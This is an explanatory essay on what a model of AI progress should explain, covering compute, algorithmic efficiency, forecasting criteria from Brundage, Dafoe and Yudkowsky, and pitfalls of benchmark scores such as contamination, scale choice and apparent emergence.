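# What a Model of Progress in Artificial Intelligence Should Explain

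## What a model of AI progress is

A model of artificial intelligence (AI) progress is an explicit account of how the inputs to AI development produce systems with measured capabilities, and of how those inputs and capabilities change over time. Inputs are what developers use, such as computation, data, researchers' work or money. Outputs are measured results, such as test scores. Analysts modeled other technologies, including clean energy, this way before they modeled AI. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, found that existing work consisted mostly of static tests and predictions of a single date, and called for dynamic, causal models. In AI, "model" can also mean a trained program, such as the one behind a chatbot, but "system" is clearer for that meaning.

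### Benchmark, trend line, forecast and model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and each run of a system on it gives one measurement. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has a set of software tasks and an estimate of how long a skilled person needs for each. It uses a system's results to calculate the system's time horizon, the length of task that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

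A trend line is a curve through many measurements, such as METR's time horizons, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A forecast is a claim with a date, such as that systems will reach a time horizon of one month in 2029 if that trend continues. Neither explains why time horizons grow, so neither helps predict what would happen if the cause of that growth went away.

A model gives a reason for the trend. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that the computation used in AI research grew exponentially over the same years. In their model, the time horizon depends on computation and algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments that also need computation. If the growth rate of computation halves, the growth rate of the time horizon therefore halves too. When they use OpenAI's own spending projections,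 under which growth slows from about 2028, the projected date for a one-month horizon moves from 2029 to 2033. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. The result rests on the strong assumption that computation, not labour, limits research. This assumption is explicit in one of the model's equations, so a reader who rejects it can change that equation.

A straight extension of METR's line leaves out more than slower inputs. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) adds two factors that could bend the line upwards. AI systems may speed up AI research, and each doubling of the time horizon may be easier than the last. Between April and December 2025, the group's median date for full automation of coding moved three to five years later, and the group says that changes to the model moved its views more than new evidence did. A forecast without its model is therefore hard to interpret,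 because a reader can't tell whether a new date reflects new evidence about AI or changes to the model.

### What goes in and what comes out

Language systems such as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers. During training, computers change these numbers step by step until the network's outputs fit the training data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Data means the text, images and machine-made examples that the network learns from. Algorithms are the methods: the design of the network, the rule for changing its numbers, and the later rounds of refinement. Researchers find better methods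 largely by trial and error. The compute they use for these trials is called experimental compute, and it does not go into training the final system.

GPT-5 also shows why a model of AI progress needs more than one input. OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet it scored higher on several benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. A model with training compute as its only input would have ranked the two systems in the wrong order.

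Benchmark scores are one kind of output. GPT-5 solved roughly a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics on which the best systems scored under 2% when it was released in 2024. Other outputs are the time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index (a single score per system that the research institute Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks) and work completed in actual jobs. Scores also depend on inference compute, the computation a system uses while it answers. The same trained network can score higher when it has longer to work on each question, so any reported output should include the test conditions.

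### Three relations

Most models of AI progress are built on the same three relations, and differ in what they add or leave out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest recent version, a diagram of arrows between variables.

The first relation makes capability a function of compute, efficiency and data:

C = F(A × T, D)

Here C is capability, T is training compute and D is data. A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches the same test score with half the operations, A has doubled.

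The second relation describes how efficiency improves through research effort R, which combines researchers' work, experimental compute and, increasingly, the work of AI systems. Many models take its form from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for technology in general:

dA/dt = k × A<sup>1−β</sup> × R<sup>λ</sup>

The left side is the speed at which efficiency rises, and k is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k × R<sup>λ</sup> / A<sup>β</sup>. When β is above zero, ideas get harder to find as methods improve, so the same effort brings smaller percentage gains. Efficiency can then grow at a steady rate only if effort keeps growing, and in the long run efficiency's growth rate settles at λ/β times that of effort. If λ/β is one half, a fourfold increase in effort doubles efficiency.

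The third relation covers the growth of the inputs. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) divides the path from money to performance into two steps. Hardware price performance determines how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how much performance those operations produce. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI and the world economy, quantifies the first step. An Nvidia H100 chip costs about $30,000 and performs about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a year, or 10<sup>18</sup> for each dollar of its price. Large purchases cost more per operation because thousands of chips need buildings, cooling and fast connections, and because the supply chain cannot expand immediately. Better software raises the value of every chip already in place, whereas better hardware helps only with new purchases.

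Investment creates a feedback loop. More capable systems earn more revenue or raise economic output, and part of the proceeds buys more compute. There is a second loop inside the laboratory, where capable systems help find better algorithms, which raises A without new chips.

Few models include all of this. Whitfill and colleagues take spending over time as given, so they need no third relation. *GATE* has all three but leaves out the supply and quality of data. Such omissions are reasonable for some questions, but they mean that two models that use the same measurements can give different dates because one includes a bottleneck that the other leaves out.

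### Effective compute and logarithms

Efficiency became measurable once researchers asked how little compute they needed to match an older system. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used AlexNet as its baseline, the image classifier that started the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. By 2019, a network called EfficientNet-b0 reached AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less training compute. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half the operations. The size of the gain depends on the baseline. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its training had stopped there, the gain would be 30-fold.

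Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer uses 4 times as many operations as before, with methods 3 times as efficient, effective compute grows 12-fold. The new system should perform about as well as one trained with the old methods on 12 times the operations.

Researchers use logarithms because the factors multiply and quickly become large, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Hernandez and Brown estimate that the effective compute of the largest training runs grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. Training compute alone grew 300,000 times, which leaves a factor of 25 for efficiency. In powers of ten, that is 5.5 plus 1.4, or 6.9, so compute made up about four fifths of the growth on this scale. Steady exponential growth also becomes a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and a change in the growth rate appears as a bend.

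A single multiplier for efficiency is convenient, but it implies that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small experiment as in the largest training run. *GATE* makes this simplification and lists it among its limitations. Cunningham and colleagues give a similar warning about their own example, a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the resources needed to match GPT-2, an early language model. They note that a fuller measure would account for differences in scale and for what systems can do beyond predicting text.

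### Four terms for judging a model

Elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input while the others stay the same. If the elasticity of the time horizon to training compute were 0.5, then 1% more compute would lengthen the horizon by about 0.5%, and four times the compute would double it. On logarithmic axes, elasticity is the slope of the line. Whitfill and colleagues looked for a constant slope in two families of systems, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family share algorithms but differ in compute. One slope fitted the 30 data points well, though the gains flattened somewhat at the high end. The researchers do not consider two families decisive evidence.

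Identification is the question of whether the data can distinguish the effect of one cause from that of another that moves with it. Whitfill and colleagues also wrote a version of their model in which researchers' labour contributes to better algorithms. When labour and compute grow at similar rates, that version reduces to the original equation. The two versions therefore fit such data equally well, but their predictions differ once the growth rates diverge. For example, if λ/β is 1 and labour and experimental compute matter equally, halving compute growth while hiring continues as before reduces growth in the time horizon to about 63% of its old rate, compared with 50% in the version with compute alone.

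Retrodiction means deriving past events from a model that was not fitted to them. A model fitted only to language systems would pass such a test if it yielded the 44-fold drop, between 2012 and 2019, in the compute needed to train an image classifier to the same level of performance.

A backtest fits a model only to data up to a past date and scores its predictions against what followed. For example, a model fitted to results up to the end of 2023 could be tested on the systems of 2025. This is a harder test than the more common one of holding out data at random. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared around 90 versions of their model by leaving out one observation at a time and predicting it from the rest. This guards against overfitting but does not simulate forecasting, because the remaining observations include systems from later years.

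### Who uses such models

People who plan safety work need lead time. The AI Futures Project builds its model around the date when AI could replace a leading developer's entire coding staff, because the group expects research to speed up after that.

Rising efficiency creates a problem for regulators whose rules apply above a fixed amount of training compute, because developers can reach the same capability while staying below the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that studies of language systems suggest efficiency grows about 3-fold a year but cannot rule out rates anywhere from 2-fold to 6-fold. Over four years, efficiency would grow 16-fold at the lowest rate and almost 1,300-fold at the highest, so a threshold might last for years or quickly become obsolete.

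Investors already rely on scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a system's error from its size, data or compute. But customers do not pay for low error. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws. The useful output for labour policy is the share of tasks that AI can take over. *GATE* calculates this share under two extreme assumptions, that displaced workers move smoothly to the remaining tasks or that they leave the workforce for good.

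AI systems could become far better at speeding up training code, where a computer can check the result, while hardly improving at work that only an expert can judge. Cunningham and colleagues represent this case with two variables: narrow capability, which feeds back into better algorithms, and broad capability, which raises economic output. AI research could then accelerate for some time with little effect on employment. A safety team would need the narrow measure to detect the acceleration, but a labour ministry that relied on it would expect job losses too early. The ministry would also want a higher success rate than the usual 50%. The best systems that Bengio and colleagues describe completed half of the software tasks that take a person just over two hours, but reached 80% only on tasks of about 25 minutes, and even 80% is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professions.

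## Conceptual proposals: the criteria and where they come from

The three relations in the previous section can produce almost any forecast, because they don't specify what counts as capability, how to measure the inputs or how much detail to include. Researchers proposed standards for these choices in the 2010s, before most of the measurements now used in such models existed.

### Why a date for "human-level AI" is not enough

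When Brundage reviewed the field in 2015, people were arguing about mass unemployment and runaway machine intelligence using models they had rarely spelled out. AI evaluation specialists designed benchmarks to spur work on particular tasks, without including variables for time or effort or explaining how the benchmarks related to one another. Forecasters did consider time, but they mostly tried to predict when "human-level AI" would arrive. Military planners published roadmaps with milestones 5, 10 and 15 years ahead, which often seemed to be based on intuition.

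"Human-level AI" is a poor target partly because software was already far better than people at some tasks, so there may be no single moment when it reaches human level. The effects on employment also depend on systems that are less capable than people or have different abilities. Brundage thought a plausible order in which tasks become easy to automate would help policymakers, even without dates.

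Forecasts still depend heavily on how the target is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under the researchers' direction, discusses a survey of AI researchers with two targets. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work. Even with a fixed definition, framing the question differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. Better definitions would not remove all disagreement, however, since people who share definitions and data still reach different conclusions.

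### Choosing what to predict

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from the University of Oxford, lists six properties of a good forecasting target. The target should be relevant, meaning that it signals an important economic, military or technical capability. It should also be specified well enough to pass what the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls the clairvoyance test, which requires that someone who could see the future be able to answer the question without asking for clarification.

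Let E be an important event, such as AI becoming able to replace a large group of workers, and let Y be the result that forecasters watch for. Dafoe formally defines an accurate indicator as one for which P(Y | E) and P(not Y | not E) are both close to 1, so that it rarely misses the event or raises a false alarm. When E is unlikely, even high values may not make Y strong evidence of E. Suppose that both probabilities are 95% and that E has a 5% chance. In 1,000 such cases, E would occur in 50 and produce about 48 correct signals, but the other 950 would produce about 48 false alarms. Seeing Y would therefore raise the probability of E only to 50%. False alarms become more common when developers can reach the target score by a shortcut.

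Targets should also be uncertain in the near term. If every event on a list has less than a 1% chance, forecasters learn very little when none of them happens. The outcome of an event with a 50% chance gives one bit of information on average, compared with about 0.08 bits for an event with a 1% chance.

The most demanding property is that success on near-term targets should indicate success on long-term ones. Dafoe calls such targets "epistemically temporally fractal" and expects to find them where the causes at work now will still matter later. For example, predicting next year's scores from the growth of compute partly tests a model in which compute drives progress for decades, while predicting which company will announce the next system does not. The last property is that the targets, taken together, should cover different causal routes to important capabilities, because ten benchmarks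 that always rise together provide little more evidence than one.

### What a performance figure leaves out

The same vision algorithm can score higher on the world's largest cluster than on an ordinary home computer. Brundage therefore preferred to speak of "states of the art", each with its own hardware, training data and amount of human adjustment. Which one matters depends on the question, and a company that wants to put the algorithm in a consumer product learns little from the cluster's score.

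Brundage counts a given level of performance as more progress when it needs less human input, or input from less expert people. DQN, a DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games, impressed researchers partly because nobody adjusted its settings for each game or told it which visual features to look for. Similarly, a method that a non-expert can apply to a new problem represents more progress than one that needs a graduate student's labour. The comparison works only at equal performance, because additional human input can also improve a combined human-machine system.

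Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, turned this idea into a system of accounts. They list eight resources: data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human manipulation (such as supervision and teaching), computation, network facilities and calendar time. In the simplest case, the value of a system to a user is

U = B(ψ) − Σ<sub>x</sub> C<sub>x</sub>(r<sub>x</sub>)

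Here ψ is performance, B is the benefit it brings, r<sub>x</sub> is the amount of resource x, and C<sub>x</sub> is what that amount costs the user. Some costs occur once, during development, and others recur with each use. Early speech recognition needed hours of extra training for every customer, whereas later systems worked without it. If development costs $1 million and each customer costs another $100, the average cost is $1,100 with 1,000 customers and $101 with a million. A developer with many potential customers can therefore justify spending a lot to make a system general.

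Users differ in what they value, so there is often no single figure for U. In those cases the researchers look for the Pareto front, the set of systems that no rival beats on one dimension without being worse on another. They applied this to DeepMind's Go programs, with playing strength, computation and human input as the dimensions. AlphaGo Fan, the earliest version, was not on the front because AlphaGo Zero played better with less computation and learned from no human games. AlphaZero, a later program, was also off the front, although researchers regarded it as a breakthrough because the same method could play chess and shogi as well as Go. A model whose only outputs are performance and resource use would not capture that advance.

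Few developers published the figures needed for such accounts. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues examined 20 entries for Atari systems. Reporting of performance was almost complete, but only three entries gave full information about computation and none described the hardware. Where computing time was missing, the researchers roughly estimated it from the type of method and later papers. A model can therefore include the right inputs and still depend on guesses about their size.

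### How hardware, software and researchers interact

Brundage describes four links between hardware and software. Faster hardware lets developers train a larger network on more data, which raises the performance of a given algorithm. Better software can divide a calculation among many machines, so developers can use hardware that would otherwise sit idle. Improving either hardware or software can make a system faster at the same level of skill. Faster hardware also lets researchers run more experiments, which speeds up the search for better algorithms.

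Because of this effect on experiments, an analyst can't cleanly divide past progress into a hardware share and a software share. Brundage cites a study by Katja Grace, who found that algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware in several areas of computing. If some of those algorithms came from experiments that older computers could not have run, part of their contribution was due to hardware. Suppose, in the equations from the previous section, that research effort grows in step with training compute and that λ/β is one half. Each additional 1% of growth in compute then adds 0.5% to the long-run growth of efficiency and 1.5% to that of effective compute. An analyst who ignored experiments would attribute only two thirds of that 1.5% to hardware.

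Researchers are the other cause of better algorithms. Brundage suggests measuring their contribution in quality-adjusted research years, or by funding, as analysts of clean energy have done. Both measures are imperfect because one good idea can be worth more than years of ordinary work. Training data needs its own variable because it is plentiful for some tasks and scarce for others.

### From separate abilities to paid work

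A customer service job may require both language and perception. Even if one system is good at language and another at perception, a developer may not be able to combine the two abilities in a single system. Brundage borrows a possible solution from research on human intelligence, where psychologists have modeled abilities that strengthen one another. In AI, two abilities would interact positively if each improved the other, and negatively if combining them reduced performance. He leaves measuring these interactions to later research.

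Combination matters for employment because many jobs bundle several services. A waiter, for example, may bring food and also keep the customer company. Existing theories of automation left this out, and they disagreed about which tasks were difficult. In one, perception and manipulation were a general barrier. In another, machines would be suited to some kinds of perception and manipulation and people to others. All described a fixed state of technology, so they could not show when machines might overcome a barrier.

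Whether employers adopt a system also depends on demand. Brundage wanted models to include the price customers would pay, the reliability they expect and the system's worst-case performance. Suppose a system saves $10 per task but fails once in every 1,000 tasks. It loses money if a failure costs more than about $10,000, even if it performs better than a person on average. For physical work, adoption also depends on the price of robot parts and on local wages, so the same robot may be worth buying in one country but not in another.

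These requirements would be irrelevant to some other questions. One measure that Brundage discusses scores an agent across all possible environments, which is mathematically elegant but gives weight to environments with no economic importance. A profitable system may work in only a narrow range of environments. He concluded that studies of unemployment and runaway machine intelligence need different models.

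### Growth curves and the historical record

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Whether this would happen depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called for formal models that relate an investment, such as more computation or better algorithms, to the problem-solving ability it produces and the further improvements this ability makes possible.

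Returns on investment have followed different curves in different cases. Exponentially more computation gives a chess program only linear gains in search depth and, apparently, in its rating. But Intel put exponentially more research into its chips and obtained exponential growth in their speed. Chess software also improved quickly, apart from gains in hardware. By Yudkowsky's figures, Rybka 3 had a rating about 500 points above that of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, on about a fifth as many operations per second. He argues that a good causal model should be compatible with all of these cases, rather than just the one that looks most like AI, because they show how ability responds to different kinds of investment.

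Yudkowsky proposes three steps. Researchers would first write each position in the debate as a set of growth curves and state which historical facts rule out which curves. They would then put the rival positions into a common format, with a table showing which assumptions lead to which outcomes. Finally, they would build a range of models wide enough to include something like the truth, give more weight to simpler ones, and adjust the weights by how well each model accounts for history. They could test the result by changing or deleting parts and checking how much the answers change.

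Yudkowsky expected this exercise to support his view that an intelligence explosion is likely. He had reached that view through informal argument and had not built the model, so his expectation is not evidence from the method. He also thought that even a good model would answer only a handful of yes-or-no questions and would not usefully predict when the explosion would begin.

### Nine criteria

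These proposals overlap, and none is a complete checklist. The list below combines their main criteria and pairs each with a test that a model could fail.

1. A stated target. Give the definition to two judges before the result is known. If they could disagree about whether the event had happened, the target is too vague.

2. Outputs on a scale that supports the claim. If accuracy rises from 80% to 90% and then to 95%, progress has slowed when measured in percentage points, but the error rate has halved both times. A claim that progress is slowing fails if it depends on an arbitrary choice between such scales.

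3. Inputs measured separately. The model should distinguish between two systems with equal scores when one needed ten times the compute or months of expert adjustment. It fails if calendar time stands in for all the inputs.

4. A mechanism with parameters that the data can determine. Change one input in the model while the others stay the same. There should be a definite prediction, and other parameter values that fit the past equally well should not give a very different one.

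5. The research process and its feedback. Halve the compute available for experiments, or let AI systems do part of the research. If algorithms improve at the same rate as before, the model needs a reason why research effort has no effect.

6. Unevenness across tasks. Dafoe noted in 2018 that the same kind of game-playing algorithm could be far above human level in some games and far below it in others. A model fails if it gives the same date to tasks that AI mastered years apart, or assumes that abilities from separate systems will combine without loss.

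7. Success on unseen data. Run the same backtest on the model and on a simple trend line. If the line predicts better, the additional machinery has not improved the forecast.

8. Stated uncertainty about structure as well as parameters. Replace one of the equations with a reasonable alternative. If the answer falls outside the range that the modellers published, that range was too narrow.

9. No more parameters than the data support. Remove a parameter and predict the unseen data again. If accuracy stays the same, the parameter is unnecessary for prediction. Estimates that swing widely when an analyst drops one or two observations are another sign of failure.

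### The case for a trend line

A straight line on a logarithmic axis fails several of these tests, but it may still forecast better than a model that passes them. Brundage cites research in which simple exponential trends fitted a wide range of technologies surprisingly well. A trend line has few parameters, and missing records of data or labour cannot distort it.

The economist Robin Hanson, whose exchange with Yudkowsky takes up much of the 2013 paper, distrusts detailed mechanisms for other reasons. People who plan a project in detail tend to be more optimistic and less accurate than outsiders who compare it with similar projects. Theorists can also easily invent quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as the "difficulty" of making better chips. Hanson wants such concepts to prove useful in familiar cases before anyone applies them to unfamiliar ones.

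This argument is a reason for caution, but it does not show which trend a forecaster should extend. The futurist Ray Kurzweil compared advanced AI with the steady growth of computing power. Hanson compared it with the arrival of farming and industry, after which economies grew much faster. Another commentator grouped it with prophecies of a new world, none of which had come true. Each comparison leads to a different forecast, and choosing among them requires a view about what causes AI progress.

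Yudkowsky's main reply borrows an argument from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed a stable relationship between inflation and unemployment while the US central bank was trying to moderate inflation. The relationship depended on that policy, and it shifted when the bank allowed inflation to rise to reduce unemployment, because employers and workers changed their expectations. Similarly, the historical growth in chip speeds depended on engineers who thought at human speed, so there is no reason to expect the same growth curve from engineers who are software running on ever faster chips.

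Dafoe states two conditions for extending the trend in an input: the forces behind the trend must stay the same, and the input must have a known relationship to the outcome of interest. The first condition can fail without being noticed. He cites an estimate that operations per dollar had doubled every 1.2 years over a 25-year period but that the recent doubling time was 3 to 5 years. Over five years, the older rate gives an 18-fold improvement, while doubling every four years gives 2.4-fold. The second condition failed for the roboticist Hans Moravec, who calculated in 1988 how powerful a computer would need to be to match the human brain. Computers that powerful arrived in 2008, several years earlier than he had predicted, but human-level AI did not arrive with them.

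The equation for algorithmic efficiency from the previous section shows what a mechanism adds when an input stops growing. Suppose that efficiency and research effort have both been growing 3-fold a year, and that effort then stays constant. A trend line predicts an 81-fold gain in efficiency over the next four years. In the model, if g is the growth rate at the moment effort stops growing (about 1.1 a year for 3-fold growth), efficiency after t years is

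A(t) = A(0) × (1 + β × g × t)<sup>1/β</sup>

Over four years, the gain is 5.4-fold if β is 1 and about 10-fold if β is one half. Both are far below the trend line.

The example also supports part of Hanson's case. If λ equals β, both values of β fit the same steady growth before the change, so the earlier growth alone could not have shown which was right. The mechanism was enough to predict a slowdown, but not its size. It makes sense to rely on the trend line over short periods when inputs are growing steadily, and to use a causal model when one of them is about to change. The causal model's error range should include every parameter value consistent with past data.

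### Where the criteria conflict

A realistic model needs more parts than the data can support. Modelling the eight resources of Martínez-Plumed and colleagues would require 36 coefficients, eight for their separate effects and 28 for the interactions between pairs, but their own comparison has only 20 Atari entries. Adding Brundage's interactions between abilities would make the gap much wider. No method can estimate so many effects from so few observations without strong assumptions.

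Modelers have to leave things out, and they should say which way each omission pushes the result. Hanson modeled an economy run by software copies of human brains and ignored the possibility of faster or better-designed minds. When Yudkowsky objected, Hanson replied that a model usually can't include every important factor. Yudkowsky accepted this but argued that the omission made the growth estimates predictably too low. *GATE* similarly omits data, so the simulation's dates will be too early if data becomes scarce. Yudkowsky also trusts an elaborate argument more when a simple version gives mostly the same answer, which is a useful check on complexity.

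The tension between generality and purpose is easier to resolve. Brundage is right that a labour ministry and a safety team need different outputs, but both can use the same facts about compute and algorithms. Yudkowsky's common format would also let them share estimates of how inputs produce better systems. The ministry could then add prices, reliability and the mix of tasks in each job, while the safety team could add the effect of AI on research. If their forecasts still disagreed, the shared format would help them find which assumption caused the disagreement.

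Explaining progress is also different from predicting it. A model may correctly identify why progress happens but give no useful date, because the date depends on something nobody can measure. A trend line may predict next year's scores well without explaining them. Brundage valued models partly because they expose assumptions to criticism and help people make decisions, which a model can do without accurate dates. Dafoe put more weight on testing, and wanted rival theories to produce many comparable predictions so that even a failure would provide "hard evidence of our ignorance".

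Dafoe's standard is the better one for a model that claims to forecast, since discussion alone may not expose a plausible story that is wrong. But most long-range forecasts are for dates that have not yet arrived. Sarma and colleagues find that the field still has too few resolved forecasts to judge how well calibrated its methods are, and they call for independent tests of the most influential models. For now, most of the evidence has to come from near-term predictions, and deciding which of those count requires an explanation. If a model predicts next year's scores correctly because spending on compute kept growing, that success is weak evidence of how well it would predict a decade in which spending levels off.

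## Tests and workplace records: what can count as output

Near-term predictions are useful evidence only if the predicted result measures something that matters. Most are about benchmark scores, because evaluators can produce a score within days of a system's release. In 2026, OpenAI and Google also began to publish records of how often AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, finish real work for the companies' staff. The benchmarks and the workplace records lead to very different conclusions about what these systems can do.

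### What goes wrong with a percentage

A benchmark distinguishes between systems only when their scores fall in the middle of its range. A weak system and a much better one both score near zero if the tasks are too hard, and near 100% if they are too easy. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Scores that level off near the top may show only that the test lacks hard enough questions.

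Mistakes in a test lower the score that a system can reach by answering correctly. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked a sample of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which developers have long reported scores, and estimated that about 6.5% of the exam's questions contained errors. A system that knew every correct answer might therefore score only about 94%. A much higher score would require matching wrong answers in the key, which would suggest that the system had seen them before.

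Contamination occurs when a system has seen a test's answers in advance. Benchmark questions often end up on public websites, and developers train their systems on text from such sites. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote roughly 1,200 new problems in the style of a popular public set. Some systems scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, although the leading ones lost little. Even without contamination, scores can rise more than usefulness does. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl note in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers sometimes tune systems for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over well to real applications.

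Even a clean benchmark doesn't last long. Experts from over 100 fields wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, and the best score rose from about 5% to about 25% between January and October 2025. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, doubted that anyone could still create a durable benchmark. He also thought the rapid turnover was probably not just a measurement artefact, because practical uses of AI had grown at the same time. A decade-long record has to join many short-lived tests, which adds error at each join.

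### Capability has no natural unit

Even without these faults, a score of 60% would not mean twice the ability of a score of 30%. It would mean twice as many correct answers, which depends on which questions the designers chose. If they had included more questions of medium difficulty, and a system had just learned to solve such questions, its score would have risen more. Scores rank systems fairly well, but the size of the gaps between them depends partly on the designers' choices.

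This matters for any claim that progress is speeding up or slowing down. Let s be the score and c the ability it stands for, and let c = f(s), where f is some rising function. Then

d²c/dt² = f′(s) × d²s/dt² + f″(s) × (ds/dt)²

The left side is the acceleration of ability. If the score rises by the same amount every year, the first term on the right is zero, so ability accelerates if f curves upwards (f″ > 0) and decelerates if f curves downwards (f″ < 0). The scores contain no information about f, so a straight line on the chart is compatible with both.

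The two best-known charts of AI progress describe much the same progress, but it looks steady on one and explosive on the other because they use different scales. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises in roughly a straight line, while METR's time horizon rises exponentially. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon at 80% success among the systems METR has measured. Linear growth in ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

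One reply is to measure AI in hours or dollars, which have a true zero and equal steps. Hours of human work are a real quantity, but they don't measure ability. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice the figure for the previous leader, released two months earlier. If hours measured ability, those two months would have added as much as the whole earlier history of AI, which few people would accept. It makes more sense to treat an additional hour as a fact about which tasks a system can finish than as a unit of ability.

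Another reply is that the trend changed on more than one scale. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a 2026 analysis, finds that time horizons grew about 3-fold a year before 2024 and about 10-fold a year afterwards, and that the ECI has risen roughly twice as fast since early 2024. That is better evidence than a bend in a single benchmark, but the two measures aren't independent. Both rely heavily on coding and reasoning tasks, and in 2024 developers began to train systems for step-by-step reasoning. Designers also released many new mathematics and coding tests from that year on, so some of the bend could reflect tests shifting towards what the new systems do best.

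Many questions about progress can be answered without a unit of ability. Rescaling a test's scores with any increasing function doesn't change the date on which a system first passes a fixed score, the number of months by which one developer trails another, or the compute needed to match an older system. Algorithmic efficiency is also measured at a fixed level of performance, so Hernandez and Brown could report a 44-fold gain without deciding how much ability AlexNet had. A modeler who wants results that don't depend on the choice of scale should predict dates, delays and compute at fixed levels of performance, and should treat the slope of an index as a property of that index.

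### How a metric made abilities appear suddenly

A dispute in 2022 and 2023 showed how a scoring rule can change the shape of a curve. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller systems lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller systems' results. On short arithmetic problems, the scores of GPT-3 versions stayed close to zero until about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP of training compute and then rose steeply. If such jumps were common, a smooth relation between compute and capability would fail to predict the changes people most wanted to be warned about.

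Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule had produced most of the jumps. Suppose an answer has L tokens (the small pieces of text that language systems write in), the system gets each one right with probability p, and the grader accepts only a perfect answer. The score is then about p<sup>L</sup>, so for a long answer it stays near zero and then rises sharply as p steadily improves. For a ten-token answer, raising p from 50% to 80% lifts the score from 0.1% to 11%, and raising it to 95% lifts the score to 60%.

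"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in the GPT-3 family's abilities came from how answers were scored. Giving partial credit for nearly right answers made the curves smooth. With more test questions, small systems that had appeared to score zero did better than chance. In a large public collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. The paper also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image networks, where nobody had reported this, by using a harsh enough metric.

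But harsh metrics are often the right ones. A bank can't use a sum with one wrong digit, so a customer may see the ability arrive suddenly even if p improves smoothly. A model of progress can predict a smooth quantity such as p and convert it into the score that the user cares about. The conversion is the hard part, because L is rarely as easy to count as it is in arithmetic.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

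Epoch AI's index uses item response theory, a method from school and intelligence testing. Each system m has a capability C<sub>m</sub>. Each benchmark b has a difficulty D<sub>b</sub> and a slope α<sub>b</sub>, which describes how sharply the test separates systems near its own level. The expected score is

score(m, b) = σ(α<sub>b</sub> × (C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

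The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a system whose capability is one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, two units above 88%, and three units above 95%.

The formula links systems that took different tests, provided they have some tests in common. Suppose system A took only an easy test, and system B took both the easy test and a hard one. Suppose also that both slopes are 1 and the easy test's difficulty is 0. If A scores 50% on the easy test and B scores 73%, A's capability is 0 and B's is 1. If B scores 27% on the hard test, that test's difficulty is 2, one unit above B's capability. The formula then predicts that A would score about 12% on the hard test, which it never took. Epoch AI does this for all systems and benchmarks at once, using a computer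 to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together come closest to the observed scores. The data don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit. Epoch AI chose them so that GPT-5 scores 150, whereas an earlier version of the scale gave it 2.7.

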